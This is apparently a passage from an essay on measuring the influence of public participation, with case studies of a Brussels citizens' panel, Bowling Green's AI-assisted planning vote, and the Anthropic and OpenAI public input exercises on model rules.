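| Enriching | Close the street | Close the street and add a drop-off point |
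| Innovating | Nothing about benches | Install benches |
| Shifting | Close the street all week | Close it on market days only |
| Inhibiting | Build a barrier | Abandon the barrier, which residents' proposals had left out |

Residents who ask for what the council already planned to do probably don't change its decision, unless the council would otherwise have backed down.

Documents alone are rarely enough for the fourth step. Vrydagh recommends analysing them first and then interviewing people who were involved in the follow-up. Including someone who opposed the change would help, since its supporters may exaggerate the part residents played.

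### Why a match is weak evidence

Suppose residents make 20 requests and the council grants 11, a match rate of 55%. Plans dated before the requests show that the council already intended to do eight of the 11, and a new fire regulation explains another. Residents may therefore have changed two decisions, or 10% of what they asked for, but the council could still truthfully advertise the 55% match rate.

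How much a single match proves depends on how likely it was without any input:

strength of the match = chance of the match if the input mattered / chance of the match if nobody had read it

A result near 1 means the match is no evidence either way. If residents ask for clean streets, the two chances might be 98% and 95%, which gives 1.03. If a paramedic asks the council to move a planned barrier ten metres, the chances might be 50% and 1%, which gives 50. These numbers are guesses, but rough guesses are enough to tell the two cases apart. Unusual requests are probably the easiest to trace when a council grants them, because few other people could have supplied the idea. The idea behind a popular request could just as easily have come from a lobby group, a neighbouring town or the councillors themselves.

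The sponsor may also have given participants the idea. For example, if a council opens its consultation with a presentation on cycle lanes, some participants will probably ask for them.

A council that redesigns many streets could measure residents' influence more directly. Suppose it picks ten of 20 streets at random, and for those ten, officials read the summary of residents' input before they write a first draft. For the other ten, they write the draft first. If the first set of drafts includes 40% of residents' requests and the second includes 25%, reading the summaries first raised the share by about 15 percentage points. Officials would then read the remaining summaries and revise the second set of drafts, so no residents would lose their say. The estimate would be rough with so few streets, and most sponsors don't make enough similar decisions to try this. But any sponsor can ask its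 officials to write and date a first draft before they open the summary.

### A paper trail in Brussels

Vrydagh applied these methods to a citizens' panel that didn't use AI but left good records. In October and November 2017, 40 randomly selected residents of the Brussels region spent four days discussing transport and neighbourhoods. A parliamentary committee turned their advisory recommendations into a resolution, which the regional parliament passed in May 2018. The parliament invited the transport minister to discuss it the following month. The transport administration then worked it into a ten-year mobility plan, and the regional government approved the first version in April 2019.

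A researcher can follow a recommendation through each of these texts and see where the wording changed, but it is harder to show that the recommendation began with the panel. The administration had already consulted interest groups and collected ideas from the public online, and it presented its own main policy directions to the panel. If a recommendation resembles the final plan, the idea may have come from the panel, the administration or somebody else.

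Vrydagh found that the measured impact changed with the method, which is a good reason to distrust any single match rate. Combining documents with interviews can also reveal effects outside the plan. For example, Vrydagh mentions that citizens' panels became an established part of the Brussels parliament, which a comparison of recommendations with a transport plan would not show.

### Nine initiatives in Bowling Green

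The influence of the online vote in Bowling Green, Kentucky, is harder to trace because residents' ideas passed through several groups of people. About 100 community leaders were already working on a long-term plan for surrounding Warren County, which expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents contributed and voted on 3,940 ideas. Innovation Engine, the local firm that ran the project, promised in its public report on the vote, *We Asked. You answered* (2025), that volunteers would use the ideas to make recommendations to county leaders. The county did not promise to adopt anything.

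According to Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), eight volunteer "pillar" groups, on subjects such as housing and tourism, then reviewed the AI-generated report and combined residents' ideas with their own. With guidance from a steering committee, Innovation Engine merged the groups' recommendations into nine priority initiatives, which the county's governing body received on 30 April 2026.

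The plan gives no vote figures for its initiatives, so readers have to match votes to initiatives themselves. Some of the most popular ideas appear in Swietek's *What Could BG Be? Opinions abound* (2025), a local newspaper report, and in Apolitical's case study. Others appear in Innovation Engine's list of subjects that residents raised often.

| What residents asked for | Sign of support | What the nine initiatives include |
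|---|---|---|
| Redevelopment of the riverfront | Over 80% positive | Parks, restaurants, music and mixed-use building |
| Local colleges and industry working together on training | 52 agree, 0 disagree | Work placements and a workforce academy |
| Specialist healthcare without a drive to Nashville | Among the most supported | Recruitment of specialists and more telehealth |
| Protection of historic buildings | Among the most supported | Zoning for historic areas and money for restoration |
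| Affordable housing for young people | 29 agree, 0 disagree | A wider range of attainable housing, but no target for new homes |
| Sidewalks and walkability | Raised often | Greenways and alternatives to driving |
| Stormwater infrastructure around the Barren River | 52 agree, 0 disagree | Not mentioned |
| A more attractive Old Louisville Road | 58 agree, 0 disagree | Not mentioned |
| Less traffic on Scottsville Road | Raised often | Not mentioned |
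| Preparation for floods and disasters | Raised often | Not mentioned |

These rows aren't a representative sample of the 3,940 ideas, so the share that match means little. The unanimous votes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because fifty-two voters are less than 1% of participants and the figures leave out anyone who passed. Even so, it seems strange to leave flooding and traffic on the main shopping road out of a plan for a county that expects more than 80,000 extra people.

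The plan also doesn't mention homelessness, although the software had filed 80 ideas under homelessness and related social services. Passenger rail, which Innovation Engine's report had included among the highlights, is missing too.

There may be good reasons for these omissions. One road may be too small for a 25-year vision, and another public body may be responsible for drainage. Local planners are also using the votes to prepare a separate land-use plan for 2027, so an idea missing from the nine initiatives could still influence that plan. But a resident who voted for flood protection can't tell whether the volunteers rejected it, passed it to someone else or never discussed it.

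The published highlights show no obvious source for some parts of the plan, such as a concierge service for skilled workers considering a move to the area, a clearinghouse for employers' health data, and planning in five-year cycles. The plan's first initiative is to promote the area with a single story of "oneness". Residents did submit 237 ideas about community pride and image, but one of the eight volunteer groups was already devoted to storytelling, so the initiative may have come from that group. A resident may still have proposed any of these things. Innovation Engine promised to publish the full data, which would let someone check.

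Volunteers can reasonably add their own ideas, and Warren County openly describes the initiatives as combined recommendations. But it would be wrong to present all nine as what 8,000 residents asked for.

### The riverfront claim

Warren County most often cites riverfront redevelopment as evidence that the vote mattered. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told the local newspaper in April 2025 that the idea had received over 80% positive feedback. But so did more than half of all the ideas, so this figure doesn't set the riverfront apart. The plan also proposes to build on riverfront parks and whitewater activities "already in development", so the volunteers who wrote it would probably have included the riverfront even without looking at any votes.

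Gorman makes a more specific claim in Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*: the data led the county to approach the federal government about funding. If so, the vote may have sped up a project the county already wanted, which would be an enriching influence at most. One could check whether the county had asked for the money before February 2025 and whether its request mentions the vote. A grant would still be only partly due to residents, since federal officials have their own reasons for funding riverfronts.

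Google Cloud also reports that 83% of local residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. The company sells the AI model behind the report, and it doesn't say how many people were surveyed or how. Apolitical attributes the same figure to participants, who are probably more favourable than other residents. In either case, people were predicting what the report would do, so the figure is evidence of their confidence in the exercise but doesn't show whether it influenced the plan.

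The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can test directly whether the plan served some kinds of residents better than others, but the subjects of the ideas provide a few clues. Residents submitted 32 ideas about integrating immigrants and refugees, and the plan includes a programme to help them find work that suits their skills. Residents also submitted 21 ideas about support for LGBTQ+ people, which the nine initiatives don't mention. RefugeBG, a local organisation that supports refugees, had people in two of the eight volunteer groups, and taking part in those groups may have influenced the plan more than a high agreement rate in the votes did.

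The most useful evidence would be the groups' notes from before the vote. If the notes already contain an initiative, the vote can at most have strengthened it. The county could also publish a short reply to each of the hundred most supported ideas.

### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have asked the public about the rules for their models. These rules are easier to trace than a county's plans because the companies publish them. In 2023, Anthropic was training its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on their own principles. The researchers built a second constitution from statements with broad support across the opinion groups and trained a model on it.

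In the experiment, Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, so it could see what would have happened without the public's input. A town can't make this comparison. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. The public's input therefore made a measurable difference, but only to a research model.

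The change to Anthropic's actual products was smaller. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, and credited this research as the source. That credit and the previously published constitution make the change easy to trace. But Anthropic added only one principle, and the announcement didn't explain why it left out others that the public had supported.

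### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It released a major update in February 2025 (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025), and this version is the baseline for the public exercise that followed.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on that exercise, which involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Participants saw between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec, but OpenAI had selected the requests to cover parts of it on which reasonable people might disagree. This design made the task manageable, but it gave participants no direct way to propose a rule on a subject OpenAI hadn't chosen.

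To compare participants' views with its existing rules, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time, but that agreement can't count as influence because they already shared the company's view. Most of the opportunity to influence the rules was in the other 20%. Those disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure also depends on the AI model's reading of the rules, which OpenAI acknowledges could differ from one model to another.

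OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read participants' preferences and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants, so they had no chance to object if a proposal misread them.

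### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new rule keeps that condition but allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party.

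This visibly changed the text, but OwnYourAI describes the change as a clarification. OpenAI uses that word when participants' wishes already fit its principles but the wording was unclear. The public may therefore have helped OpenAI express a policy more clearly without changing the policy. Testing this would require giving the same political requests to models trained before and after the new wording, and even then other changes in training might explain a difference.

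OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed, saying it needed more research and better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary of the same announcement, reports the same two decisions.

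The reason for refusing tailored political content is fairly strong. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a message that seems harmless in one conversation could be dangerous if a campaign sent a different version to every voter. A refusal like this shows the limits of asking people to rank answers without discussing the wider consequences, not that the company ignored them.

The request for erotica is a good test of the fourth step. It matched a position OpenAI already held, so granting it would not prove that participants had any influence. A year later, OpenAI still hadn't granted it. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reported that ChatGPT's "adult mode" had no launch date after repeated delays.

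### How minority views fared in the data

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. It published more of the underlying data in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe about 15,000 criteria for good answers, some prepared in advance and some written by participants. People rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Researchers can use these ratings to score a chatbot's answers. Before the total is put on a common scale, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

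contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so someone with an unusual concern had no chance to win support for it, and each of these criteria has only its author's rating. Even if that rating is a 10, the criterion contributes 10 × 1 = 10, while a prepared criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average contributes 8 × 2 = 16. Taking the fourth root of the number of ratings reduces the advantage of widely rated criteria. Without it, the contributions would be 10 and 128.

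The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each request, and they warn that it often reflects dominant views. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. The full list has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another against adding religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the short version has neither. If a company trained its models on the short version, they would be easier to assess, but the company would lose any sign that people had disagreed about religion.

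Later documents don't make it easier to connect particular people's input to particular rules. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and exercises like this one, has led to many changes, but it doesn't match individual changes to those sources. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text without a public vote.

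### Comparing the four cases

| | Brussels, 2017 | Bowling Green, 2025–26 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise the parliament and the minister | Inform volunteers' recommendations to the county | Supply principles for a research model | Inform proposals for internal review |
| Output | A citizens' resolution | Votes and an AI-generated report, then nine initiatives | A constitution from the public | Rankings, reasons and proposed rule changes |
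| Reply | A parliamentary resolution and an invitation to the minister to discuss it | A public report on the votes, but no reply to each request in the plan | A published study | Some adopted and refused changes, with reasons |
| Traceable change | Recommendations carried into a mobility plan, and panels established in parliament | Talks about riverfront funding, according to the head of the county | A less biased research model and one principle in Claude 3 | Clearer wording on political content |

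The companies' changes are the easiest to trace, but that doesn't mean their participants had the most influence. A company can easily reword one sentence in a public document, and everyone can see the change. If Warren County builds more housing because residents asked for it, the effect on people's lives will be far greater, but with so many other causes involved, nobody may ever be able to isolate the vote's effect. Governments are also more likely to carry out proposals that are cheap, fit existing policy and already have support among officials, and they might have carried those out anyway.

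Some influence could therefore be real but impossible to prove. The Brussels panel may look more influential than an online vote whose results reached officials mainly through conversations, because its records are better. A sponsor that wants credit for listening has a reason to keep good records. The town council could publish each draft of its market street scheme with the changes marked, and beside each change list the comments that prompted it or note that it came from somewhere else.
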